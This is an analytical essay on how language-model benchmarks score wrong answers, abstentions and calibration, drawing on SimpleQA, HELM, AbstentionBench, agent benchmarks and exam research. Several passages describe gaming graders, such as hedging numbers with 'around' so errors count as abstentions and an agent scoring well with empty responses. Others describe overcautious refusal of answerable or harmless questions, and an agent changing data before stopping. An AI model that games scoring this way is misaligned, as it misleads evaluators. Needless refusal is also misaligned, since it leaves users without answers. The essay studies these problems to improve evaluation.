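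A sweep re-scores existing answers, so it does not show how a model would behave if a user told it the stakes. To learn that, a maintainer has to state the penalty in the question and run the model again at each setting, as Kalai and colleagues did at four thresholds. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56, which is affordable, but it used short factual questions. Long problems like FrontierMath's would cost much more to run.

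Stating the penalty also removes most of the original objection. If the question itself specifies that an abstention earns 75% of the credit, the maintainer no longer has to guess how harmful errors are in real life. The test then measures whether a model can adjust to whatever stakes it is given. Kalai and colleagues admit that real users rarely specify a threshold. A test with the usual prompt, which states no penalty, is closer to everyday use, but somebody still has to decide how much an error on it should count.

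Ravikumar wants the abstention rate published because models with the same score can behave very differently. Two models could each be right on 85% of the questions they attempt, while one abstains on 5% of the test and the other on 40%. The first would get about 81% of the test right and 14% wrong, and the second would get 51% right and 9% wrong. For any user whose threshold is below 85%, the model that answers more is better, even though both have the same accuracy per attempt.

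An overall abstention rate can hide which users go without answers. A model that knows little medicine in Swahili should abstain more often on medical questions in Swahili, but it might also abstain more often on questions it could have answered. Ravikumar recommends publishing the rate separately for each language and group, along with accuracy on attempted questions of similar difficulty, because a high rate is justified only where the model knows less.

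Readers may still want one number. As Ravikumar puts it, "practitioners rank", and three columns don't produce a single ranking. A company choosing a model may look at dozens of benchmarks and have no time to work out its threshold for each. A composite index also needs a single figure from every test. If the maintainer doesn't supply that figure, other people will, and on SimpleQA they often chose plain accuracy.

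Averaging the sweep gives a single number. Because each line is straight, the average over all thresholds from 0 to 100% equals the score at 50%, so it ranks the models as the net score does. A maintainer who knows nothing about the readers' stakes and weights every threshold equally therefore ends up with a penalty of 1. Equal weighting is still a choice, and a medical benchmark would have good reason to give high thresholds more weight, but a penalty of 1 is easier to defend than a penalty of zero. Artificial Analysis uses the same penalty in its knowledge test. According to Ravikumar, only three of 36 models scored above zero on it, and the company published the results anyway.

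### HELM's seven metrics and its later average

Stanford's HELM project set out to avoid ranking models on accuracy alone. *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022) announced an evaluation of 30 models on 16 core scenarios, each a task in a particular setting. For each scenario, the project measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, to make trade-offs visible and keep the other six from becoming "second-class citizens to accuracy".

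Most of these metrics were gone from the general leaderboard a year later. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) described the original HELM as comprehensive but "quite heavyweight" and introduced a smaller version, *HELM Lite*, that covered only capabilities. They dropped robustness and fairness because their simple measures of both were closely correlated with accuracy, and they moved safety to a separate benchmark. They dropped calibration because the developers of many newer models no longer let outsiders see the probabilities that the models assign to their answers.

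Losing calibration was more serious than losing robustness. If robustness rises and falls with accuracy, a ranking on accuracy covers both reasonably well. But Bommasani and colleagues had found that the relationship between accuracy and calibration could change direction depending on the scenario and on how they prompted the models, so accuracy was a poor substitute for calibration. HELM's maintainers dropped calibration for a practical reason, not because a penalty was hard to choose. That reason also wouldn't have prevented them from counting abstentions, which requires no access to probabilities.

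HELM Lite used one default accuracy metric for each scenario and then had to combine the results. Liang and colleagues thought it dubious to average metrics with different meanings, so they ranked models by mean win rate. This is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged across scenarios. It avoids putting different metrics on a common scale, but a model's result depends on which other models are in the table.

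*HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) dropped the win rate for that reason, and because tiny differences in score could reverse ranks. Its leaderboard uses one metric for each of its five scenarios and ranks models by the unweighted average, with the WildBench rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Stanford CRFM's software documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still lists metrics for efficiency, bias and toxicity, so the tools remain available even though the leaderboard has narrowed.

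The conversion of the WildBench rating is as much a value judgement as an error penalty is. It treats one extra point from the grading models as equal to 11 more percentage points on graduate-level science questions, a ratio few users would choose on their own. The conversion can also decide which model ranks first. At launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.679 to 0.674, a margin equal to less than a quarter of a point on WildBench's ten-point scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on both multiple-choice tests, while Gemini 2.0 Flash led mainly because of its mathematics results. HELM's maintainers published this average because a ranking was useful and the weights were reasonable, and a penalty of 1 could be defended on the same grounds.

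### The calibration column on Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and displays each model's calibration error beside it, with a note that calibration is an important metric.

In principle, good calibration would serve different users better than any penalty could. If a model's answers were right 60% of the time when its stated confidence was 60%, each reader could set a personal threshold and ignore answers below it. The pharmacist would discard a 60% answer that the film fan would keep. This only works if readers see the confidence and act on it, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that all of them do.

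As Kalai and colleagues objected, calibration error is also no substitute for a count of false answers. Abstentions make the mismatch worse. Suppose one model answers 1,000 questions, gets 300 right and always states 30% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but it gives 700 false answers. A second model answers only 400 of the questions, gets 300 right and always states 95% confidence. It is right on 75% of its attempts, so its calibration error is 20 points, but it gives only 100 false answers. Ranking by calibration error would put the first model ahead, even though it gives seven times as many false answers.

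Calibration error can also fall when a model becomes more accurate but no less confident. A model that always claims 95% confidence has a calibration error of 90 when it gets 5% of the questions right and 55 when it gets 40% right. The most accurate model on the text-only leaderboard in March 2026 scored 37.7% with a calibration error of 57, the same error a model that always claimed 95% would have at that accuracy.

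Scale AI describes the calibration errors at HLE's launch as strong evidence of hallucination. They exceeded 80%, while accuracies were below 10%. The inference is sound for those models, because such a large calibration error at such low accuracy means that most answers were both confident and wrong. It depends on both numbers and weakens as accuracy rises.

Even so, the calibration column contains information that the ranking doesn't use. In March 2026, the top three models were tied for first under Scale AI's ranking method, with accuracies between 36.2% and 37.7%, but their calibration errors were 57, 42 and 46. The model with the lowest calibration error on the leaderboard, 36, was tenth on accuracy.

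## The case that abstentions cannot be graded reliably

With accuracy-only scoring, a grader only has to decide whether each response is correct. With an error penalty, the grader must also decide whether each response that isn't correct is a wrong answer or an abstention. This is easy when a model replies "I don't know", but harder when it hedges, gives a range, lists several candidates, asks what the user meant, or stops before reaching an answer. If a grader can't sort these replies consistently, a model could lose points for its phrasing rather than its mistakes.

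### Eight replies to one question

Suppose a benchmark asks what year Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and the answer key gives 1859. The table shows how two language-model graders would label eight replies, based on their published instructions. The SimpleQA instructions come from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), and those for Artificial Analysis's knowledge test come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). "Probably" marks a label based on a general definition rather than a closely matching example or rule.

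| Reply | SimpleQA grader | AA-Omniscience grader |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| "Which edition do you mean?" | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1859." | Correct | Probably correct |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1861." | Incorrect | Probably incorrect |
| "I don't know, but it could have been 1859 or 1861." | Incorrect | Not attempted |
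| "Some time in the 1850s." | Probably not attempted | Partially correct or incorrect |
| "I can't help with that request." | Probably not attempted | Not attempted |
| An empty reply, or one that stops before the year | Probably not attempted | Not attempted |

The two graders label the list of candidates differently. At a penalty of 1, a model would lose one point for the list under SimpleQA's instructions and none under AA-Omniscience's. At a penalty of 9, it would lose nine points or none. Both labels are defensible, because the model admitted that it didn't know but also offered the reader a false date, so a maintainer has to settle such cases by convention. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of SimpleQA, changed the label for lists of guesses to "not attempted" so that a model gains nothing by listing them.

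The vague date is harder for AA-Omniscience's grader to classify. Its instructions reserve "partially correct" for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, yet one of their examples marks the version number "1.5" as incorrect because the key is "1.5.0". AA-Omniscience's index gives partially correct answers zero, the same as abstentions, so choosing between the two labels changes the score by a point. The instructions are also inconsistent about excess detail. When the key is 100 million, "100.2 million" is correct, but when the key is 28, "28.1 million" is only partially correct.

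SimpleQA's grading instructions appear to let a model avoid the penalty for wrong numbers by putting "around" before every number it gives. If the correct answer is 120k, "100k" is graded as incorrect, but "around 100k" is graded as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the correct answer. The instructions also allow a right answer to be hedged, so "around 120k" would presumably count as correct, and the model would keep the points for its right guesses. Wei and colleagues report that 15.3% of SimpleQA's answers are numbers.

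An error penalty gives developers a reason to look for wording that makes a wrong answer pass as an abstention, and training could produce such wording without anyone intending it. The wording would be useless under accuracy-only scoring, which gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score. This is a better argument against penalties than occasional grading mistakes are. Maintainers can respond with a stricter rule, for example by counting any specific number outside an accepted range as wrong, however much the model hedges. *SimpleQA Verified* already sets an accepted range for each numerical question.

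### How often graders get it wrong

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 with each label, and disagreed with the grader on two, though they say this was not a formal study. In another check, a person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. Fifteen of those 56 were right, so more than a quarter of these "incorrect" verdicts were wrong, though the mistakes affected only 1.5% of all the answers. These mistakes had nothing to do with abstention and would have lowered an accuracy score too.

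The most direct evidence on abstentions comes from *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart of SimpleQA, which found that SimpleQA's grading instructions led the grader to label too many wrong answers as not attempted. On one model's outputs, the grader agreed with human experts only 75.27% of the time about whether a response was wrong or not attempted. Adding three kinds of counterexample to the instructions raised agreement to 97.58%. A maintainer who reuses a grading prompt without checking it could mislabel a large share of these responses, but fixing the prompt may take only an afternoon. The improved prompt might do worse on a model that hedges differently from the one tested.

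Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it matched human grading better than three other models did, but they give no agreement rate. They also ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found that the scores hardly varied. This makes random error less of a concern, but a grader that consistently misreads one kind of hedge would produce equally stable scores.

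Agreement is lower on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that tests whether models recognize questions they shouldn't answer directly. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's language-model judge agreed with human labels 82.3% of the time, while the original paper, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), reports 88%. Kirichenko and colleagues had people label 300 responses as full, partial or no abstention and settled disagreements by discussion. They used half of the responses to refine the judge and the other half to test it. In the table, precision is the share of the judge's "abstention" labels that were right, and recall is the share of real abstentions that the judge recognized.

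| Judge | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

All three judges missed at least a sixth of the abstentions, and the larger models were no better at finding them. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the smallest model because it was cheap and had the highest recall. With about 150 responses in the final test, the margin of error on each agreement rate is around five percentage points, so the differences in overall agreement mean little. The judges date from 2024, so current models may do better.

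These figures don't apply to short factual questions, because AbstentionBench defines abstention much more broadly than SimpleQA does. AbstentionBench counts a model as abstaining if it replies "Leopards don't have wings" when asked whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. It also counts a reply that gives several perspectives on a subjective question, or an approximate answer with a warning that it may be out of date. People could reasonably disagree about whether many such replies are abstentions.

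The judge's instructions may also have biased it. They included the dataset's label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label could be unreliable. A judge that relied on this label would tend to mark abstentions where they were appropriate and miss unnecessary ones. A maintainer who adopts such a judge should leave that label out of its instructions.

### What a grading error costs

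Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, 300 of which are abstentions, and the grader marks 10% of the abstentions as wrong answers. On a scale where a perfect score is 100, those 30 mistakes lower the score by 3 points if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and by 27 points if it is 9, but they don't change accuracy. The table compares this with 30 mistakes of other kinds.

| 30 mistakes in 1,000 responses | Accuracy | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 9 |
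|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions marked wrong | 0 | −3 | −27 |
| Wrong answers marked as abstentions | 0 | +3 | +27 |
| Correct answers marked wrong | −3 | −6 | −30 |
| Correct answers marked as abstentions | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Confusing an abstention with a wrong answer is the only grading error that doesn't affect accuracy. Other errors do, although a high penalty for wrong answers magnifies some of them. Marking a correct answer wrong lowers the score by one point under accuracy-only scoring and by ten points with a penalty of 9.

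The loss of 27 points is less serious than it looks, because a high penalty also widens the gaps between models' scores. In Kalai and colleagues' results for SimpleQA's usual prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on 33% of the questions and GPT-5 on 7%. If a grader had marked a tenth of each model's abstentions as wrong answers, Claude would have lost 3.3 points at a penalty of 1 and GPT-5 0.7, enough to reverse their order because Claude led by only two points. At a penalty of 9, Claude would have lost about 30 points and GPT-5 about 6, but Claude led by 114 points and would have stayed well ahead.

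A grader's errors can cancel out in the total score if they go in opposite directions. Suppose AbstentionBench's rates held for the 1,000 responses above, and every mistake confused an abstention with a wrong answer. The Llama 3.1 8B judge would mark 51 abstentions as wrong answers and about 40 wrong answers as abstentions, so the score at a penalty of 1 would be only about a point too low. GPT-4o, despite slightly better overall agreement, would make the first mistake 69 times and the second about 10 times, so the score would be about 6 points too low. Maintainers should therefore publish how often the grader errs in each direction, because an overall agreement rate can hide a large bias.

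Grading errors also weaken the incentive to abstain, but they don't remove it. Let e be the share of abstentions that the grader marks wrong. An abstention then earns −Le on average instead of 0, and answering pays when

p − L(1 − p) > −Le, or p > (1 − e) × L/(1 + L).

If a grader marks 10% of abstentions as wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 50% to 45% at a penalty of 1, and from 90% to 81% at a penalty of 9. A developer who tuned a model to this grader would still have good reason to make it withhold low-confidence guesses. The threshold reaches zero, as under accuracy-only scoring, only if the grader marks every abstention as a wrong answer. Imperfect grading is therefore a weak reason to keep a rule that treats all abstentions as errors.

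This calculation assumes that the grader misreads every model equally often. If it misreads one model's style much more than another's, the ranking can be badly wrong, and no choice of penalty will fix it.

### When unreadable output passes for caution

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran into an extreme case with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can call a software function with the right arguments. In some questions, none of the functions provided fit the request, and the right response is to call none of them. The program that read the responses could read only function calls in a standard format. One reasoning model wrote its calls in a different format, so the program recorded that it had made no call.

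The program could not read the reasoning model's calls, so it credited the model with correct abstentions on 97.5% of the questions where no function fitted. Among the models whose calls it could read, the best, Qwen3-8B, scored 91.5% and the worst scored 46.0%. Verma recognized the fault and excluded the reasoning model from the comparison, but a leaderboard that ran the test automatically would have ranked that model first at abstaining.

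The same parser fault reduced the model's score on ordinary calls to 10.5%. Accuracy was therefore as vulnerable to the fault as abstention scoring, though the error ran in the opposite direction. A maintainer can detect this kind of failure by checking how often a model appears to abstain on questions where a function does fit.

Output limits cause a similar confusion. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and changed only the maximum response length. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses hit the limit and accuracy was 51.55%. At 1,024 tokens, 0.2% hit it and accuracy was 93.18%. A grader following SimpleQA's definitions would probably label many of the unfinished responses as not attempted, so the same model would look cautious at one setting and confident at the other. AA-Omniscience's instructions explicitly count an empty response as not attempted, so a technical failure scores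 the same as an admission of ignorance.

An unfinished response doesn't show that a model was unsure, so maintainers shouldn't count it as an abstention. Software that runs models can usually record why each response ended, which lets maintainers label unfinished responses separately and rerun them with a higher limit.

Maintainers still use accuracy despite grading problems at least as large as these. Verma also graded one saved set of GSM8K responses with three different rules for finding the final answer in the text, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Maintainers deal with this by settling on one rule, publishing it and correcting it when it fails, and they could treat abstentions the same way.

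### Code, agents and long documents

These remedies work only if a response contains a recognizable abstention and the grader can detect it. SWE-bench checks only whether the repaired code passes the unit tests. An agent that stops and explains that the bug report is ambiguous fails, just as it would if it had submitted a patch that broke the program. Yet stopping is sometimes the right decision, as on the SWE-bench Verified task whose test required an unstated function name. An agent couldn't have worked out the name and had nobody to ask.

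*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the same gap in several other agent benchmarks. In AgentBench's database tasks, the grader compares the final state of a table with the expected one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked. WebArena, which sets tasks on websites, limits the number of steps, so an agent that uses steps for verification may run out before it finishes. GAIA grades only the final answer.

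They also cite a finding that current graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. An abstention label would separate those two results. But graders that check only the final state can also give credit to an agent that does nothing. On τ-bench, a test of agents that talk to users and call tools, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, more than GPT-4o, because the grader accepted any outcome that matched the expected one, however the agent had reached it. Before adding credit for abstaining to such a test, a maintainer would have to make sure that doing nothing didn't already earn points.

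Agents also abstain partway through a job. An agent asked to merge two customer databases might delete the duplicates and then stop because it can't tell which address is current. It admits its uncertainty, but it has already changed the data, perhaps irreversibly. Giving it the same zero as an agent that asked about the addresses before changing anything would ignore the damage. The grader needs to know what the agent did before it stopped as well as what it reported.

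Long responses raise a different problem, because they can contain correct statements, errors and abstentions at once. Wei and colleagues restricted SimpleQA to short answers partly because long responses often make dozens of factual claims. A biography might give 40 correct facts and two false ones, and state openly that the subject's birthplace is unknown. No single label describes it, so the grader would have to score each claim. Even then, the grader couldn't identify some abstentions. If the biography leaves out the birthplace, the grader can't tell whether the model was unsure, forgot it or thought it unimportant. WildBench's ten-point rubric avoids scoring each claim by judging the whole response, but that is too coarse to reward a single honest admission.

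### Making abstentions easier to recognize

On short factual questions, most of the ambiguity disappears if the prompt tells the model exactly how to abstain. The AA-Omniscience prompt partly does this by asking for only the answer and telling the model to say clearly if it doesn't know or needs more context. A stricter prompt could require either one answer or a fixed phrase for abstaining. A program could then count the abstentions without interpreting anything, and a list of candidate answers would break the rules.

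But the test would then no longer measure some useful behaviour, such as hedging. "Probably 1859, but check" is often more helpful to a reader than either a bare date or a bare "I don't know". A maintainer who wants to know how models behave under the usual prompt would still need a grader that can score hedged answers.

In *VB*, Tripathi (2026) made abstention a fixed label. Each question asks whether something is visible in a photograph, and the model must return a structured record with "true", "false" or "abstain", a reason code and a confidence. On the 300 main questions, abstentions ranged from 14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 78 for GPT-5, and counting them required no judgement by a grader. The reason codes also give the model's reason for abstaining, such as a blocked view or an object outside the picture.

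But 49 of Qwen3-VL-8B's responses to those questions didn't follow the format, so the program couldn't read them. Tripathi reported them separately, but if he had counted them as abstentions, the model's total would have risen from 50 to 99, the highest of the nine models tested. A required format can therefore put some open-weight models at a disadvantage, and Tripathi acknowledges that low scores may reflect trouble with the format rather than poor vision.

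*VB* also shows that a readable label achieves little if the scoring still favours guessing. An abstention scores 0.25, a wrong answer scores 0, and a correct answer scores the confidence the model stated. All 300 main questions have a definite true or false answer, so a model that guesses at random and always states full confidence averages 0.5, twice what it would get by abstaining.

Multiple-choice tests can adopt the same remedy by adding "I don't know" as a lettered option. This works even when a program compares the probabilities of the options, because abstention becomes one of them, but maintainers would have to start a new series of scores. Mathematics problems with a single final answer are also easy to adapt, since the model can abstain by writing a fixed word in place of the answer.

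Safety refusals need their own label. AA-Omniscience's instructions put them in the same category as admissions of ignorance, and SimpleQA's don't mention them. Neither a refusal nor an admission of ignorance gives the reader a false answer, so scoring both as zero is reasonable. But if they share a label, a high abstention rate could mean either that a model declines questions it can't answer or that an overcautious policy stops it from answering harmless medical questions. Kirichenko and colleagues left one dataset's safety questions out of AbstentionBench for this reason. When a refusal gives no explanation, the grader may have to guess the cause, but confusing the two labels wouldn't affect the score.

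None of this helps much with long documents, where a fixed phrase can mark only the gaps that the model mentions. Agents are more promising, because the software around them can record a pause as an action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a pause that blocks the agent's next step until the agent has named what is missing and then asked the user a question, run one limited check or handed over to a person. If somebody asks an agent to "give Sarah a bonus", for example, it should ask which Sarah, how much and why before it changes the payroll.

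In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios with seven model families, software that enforced such pauses blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions. Usability was between 75% and 92% on scenarios where the agent had permission to proceed, so the software sometimes interfered with legitimate work. A benchmark that rewarded every pause would encourage more unnecessary ones, so the maintainer has to label in advance which tasks call for a pause. SWE-bench would need added tasks that omit a necessary detail, and a simulated user who supplies it when the agent asks.

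## The case that a capability test should measure only correct answers

Even if abstentions could be graded perfectly, a maintainer could still object to penalties on principle, arguing that a capability test should measure what a model can do. How readily the model answers when its confidence is low is a policy that the company deploying it can change. A hospital can tell a model to abstain in those cases, and a quiz app can tell the same model to guess, without changing the model's knowledge. A score that mixes knowledge with policy obscures both. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, a 20 could belong to a model that got 60% right and 40% wrong, or to one that got 20% right and abstained on the rest.

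### How easily abstention changes

Deployers can change how often a model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, the standing instruction a deployer gives a model, that described when the model should not answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more on the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, and the share of abstentions that were unnecessary did not rise significantly.

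Training can also change how readily a model abstains. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models answer with the help of retrieved documents, compared three models that developers had fine-tuned to abstain with the models they started from. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct correctly abstained on 35.7% of the questions that called for it. Its fine-tuned version, Trust-Align 3B, did so on 89.3%, but attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered. All three fine-tuned models were on or near the best trade-off between abstaining and answering that other models had reached. With a high enough penalty for errors, such a model would rise in the rankings without having become any better at telling which questions it could answer.

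Models may sometimes abstain because the prompt offers the option, rather than because they are uncertain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports an abstention rate of 34.5% on answerable questions that came with an "Unknown" option. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised both accuracy and false abstention, so ignorance can't fully explain the abstentions. They weren't random, since they were more common where "Unknown" was correct. But a maintainer who gives credit for an "I don't know" option on a multiple-choice test may be rewarding abstentions that the option itself triggers.

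### Willingness to take risks

Educational testing has a long-running version of this dispute. According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, the right-minus-wrong formula, which is the net score under another name, dates from 1920. The usual penalty on multiple-choice exams is smaller. On a question with k options, a wrong answer costs 1/(k − 1) points, so a blind guess earns nothing on average:

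1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 0

With four options, the penalty is 1/3 and the confidence threshold is 25%, so a student who can rule out even one option should answer. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains that the method is meant to deter only random guesses among all the options. *To Guess or Not to Guess* also points out that a rational student who wants the highest expected score never does worse by answering than by omitting.

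Real students often skip questions anyway, some more than others. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports an experiment in which people took a test of practice questions for an American history exam. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap.

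*Brave boys and play it safe girls* analysed about 10,000 mathematics tests in which half the questions rewarded omissions and the other half scored them the same as wrong answers. Female participants omitted more questions than male participants when omissions were rewarded, which lowered their scores and ranks. The study recommends scoring omitted answers the same as wrong ones, which amounts to accuracy-only scoring. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) found that a large gender gap in skipped questions shrank when Chile removed penalties from its national college entrance exam. Gaps in performance also narrowed, mainly among the strongest candidates.

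Budescu and Bo (2015), in *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, give the general argument against penalizing wrong answers. They combined a standard statistical model of test performance with prospect theory, in which people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In their model, any penalty lowers the scores of fully informed test-takers more than it should, and it lowers them most for people who dislike risk and losses. The bias in the scores grows with the penalty, which matters for language models because the penalties proposed for them are much larger than those on exams. The usual exam penalty for a four-option question is one third of a point, so a penalty of 1 is three times as large and a penalty of 9 is 27 times as large.

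Other evidence suggests that the bias can be small. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, studied the Turkish university entrance exam and found that women and high-ability students were significantly more averse to risk. But this had little effect on their scores, and the penalty made the exam considerably more accurate by reducing guessing, so they favour keeping it. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* reports a field experiment with more than 500 students at a Spanish university, in which women did better than men on both parts of an exam, and by a larger margin on the part with penalties.

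### Three models with the same knowledge

Training gives language models different habits about which questions they choose to answer. Suppose three models take a test of 1,000 questions. Each is certain of 400 answers, has a 60% chance of being right on each of another 200, and has a 10% chance on each of the remaining 400. The models differ only in which questions they choose to answer.

| When the model answers | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Net score |
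|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when certain | 400 | 0 | 40% | 40 |
| When at least 60% sure | 520 | 80 | 52% | 44 |
| Always | 560 | 440 | 56% | 12 |

All three models know the same things, yet their net scores range from 12 to 44, which is the kind of variation that critics of exam penalties complain about. But their accuracy also varies, from 40% to 56%. Willingness to guess affects accuracy unless every test-taker answers every question. The people in the history experiment answered every question when there was no penalty, but language models often don't, as with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. The argument from educational testing therefore counts against accuracy scores too.

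Exam boards subtract marks for wrong answers to get a better estimate of what a student knows, and a common criticism of right-minus-wrong scoring is that it treats every error as a blind guess. For language models, the penalty can instead represent the harm a false answer does to a user. The third model's 440 wrong answers do the same harm whether they come from a lack of knowledge or a tendency to guess. A maintainer who publishes the net score shouldn't call it a measure of knowledge, which it estimates poorly, though it is a reasonable estimate of usefulness to someone whose threshold is 50%.

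### Telling the model to guess

A maintainer who wants to measure only knowledge can tell every model to answer every question, as Kalai and colleagues did on SimpleQA with an open rubric that set no penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy with the usual prompt (%) | Accuracy when told to guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 46 |
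| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 21.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 20.2 |

The instruction hardly changes the scores of models that already answered nearly everything. Claude Opus 4.5 gains 9 points, and its deficit against GPT-5 falls from 12 points to 4, so about two-thirds of the apparent gap in knowledge came from caution. GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini. Defenders of accuracy as a pure measure of capability should want this instruction in the prompt, because without it accuracy understates what a cautious model can do. The instruction is one sentence long and doesn't require anyone to agree on a penalty.

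Telling a model to guess doesn't show how it behaves in ordinary use. A model that guesses only on request is more trustworthy than one that always guesses, but the two could get the same score when told to guess. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics resemble ordinary use more closely. That is a good reason to keep testing models with the usual prompt, but not to score wrong answers and abstentions equally, since a maintainer can use the usual prompt and still penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such a test, with penalties suited to each question, could also measure whether a model recognizes which errors would be serious.

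### Knowing when an answer is likely to be right

A deployer can choose how confident a model must be before it answers, but the model still has to judge how likely each answer is to be right, and an instruction can't supply that judgement. If a model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are correct, telling it to be careful will make it answer less often without making its answers any better.

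The SimpleQA results allow a rough estimate of this ability. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but on only about 9% of the extra ones it answered when told to guess. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures are 55% and about 27%, assuming it answered every question when told to guess. Both models withheld answers that were much less likely to be right than the ones they gave, and the gap was larger for GPT-5-mini. The estimates are rough because the instruction to guess may also have changed answers the models would have given anyway.

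Recognizing what one doesn't know looks like a capability by any ordinary definition. It is useful, varies between models, and can be too weak for a deployer's needs, as when four leading models scored below zero at high stated thresholds. Medical schools treat the same ability as part of a student's competence. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades* says that one aim of penalties on their exams is to encourage students to recognize what they don't know, an attitude considered desirable in clinical practice. Exams that count only correct answers don't encourage this, because nearly everyone answers every question.

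### Separate tests for honesty

Someone who accepts all this could still want accuracy-only capability tests and a separate set of tests for honesty. Several honesty tests already exist. SimpleQA counts abstentions separately from errors, and Ravikumar describes FACTS as a factuality leaderboard that reports both accuracy and how often models hedge. AbstentionBench includes questions that nobody could answer, such as how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. Penalizing wrong answers on an exam like HLE would not test whether models recognize such questions, because HLE's questions are all supposed to have answers. AbstentionBench also records unnecessary abstentions, so a model can't do well on all its measures by always declining.

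These tests are good diagnostic tools but have little influence on rankings. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination tests rarely make it onto leaderboards, and that lower scores on all the other tests could outweigh even an ideal one. Suppose a leaderboard averages ten tests, nine that count only correct answers and one that measures honesty. A developer trains a model to abstain when unsure, and it loses 3 points on each of the nine but gains 20 on the honesty test. Its average falls by 0.7 points. The average would rise only if the honesty score rose by more than 27 points. Separate reporting can also fail within a single benchmark. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3, where accuracy became the headline result for SimpleQA.

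Separate tests are also easier to learn by rote. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) examined models that answer questions about a robot's surroundings, some of which can't be answered from the images. After fine-tuning on examples, the models relied mostly on the wording of the question, and words such as "who" and "design" had a large influence. They gave identical answers to the same question in different scenes, and simple text classifiers that never saw the images did just as well. Specially written unanswerable questions are more likely to contain such clues than ordinary exam questions, where whether a model should abstain depends on what it knows.

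### Whether users want to hear "I don't know"

Another defence of scoring only accuracy is that users usually want an answer. Wei Xing, writing in *The Conversation* in 2025, argued that a chatbot that often said "I don't know" would drive its users away. Too much abstention is clearly a problem. Trust-Align 3B, for example, declined to answer more than half of the questions it could have answered. People who want more abstention accept this. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, say that models should abstain only in critical cases rather than refuse every vague request.

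Xing's argument is a prediction, which a company could test by giving groups of users versions of a chatbot with different abstention rates and comparing how many return. But users who prefer the version that abstains less may not know when its confident answers are false, and many of those who return might have left if they had checked.

A preference for answers also supports a low penalty for wrong answers rather than no penalty, and even a very low one puts GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. The argument is weaker still if abstention is a policy for deployers to set, because a company worried about losing users can then tell its model to guess more, whatever rule the benchmark uses.

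### Progress through post-training alone

Ravikumar thinks the strongest objection to his own position is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have improved how their models abstain without any change in benchmark scoring. They did this through post-training, the training that follows the initial learning from large amounts of text. The SimpleQA results fit this account, since GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than the older o4-mini. If developers can make this much progress under accuracy-only scoring, reform looks less urgent.

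But some post-training has the opposite effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were made from. The pairs were DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models were on average 24% worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions, even in mathematics and science, and often invented the missing information. A larger reasoning budget improved s1.1's accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

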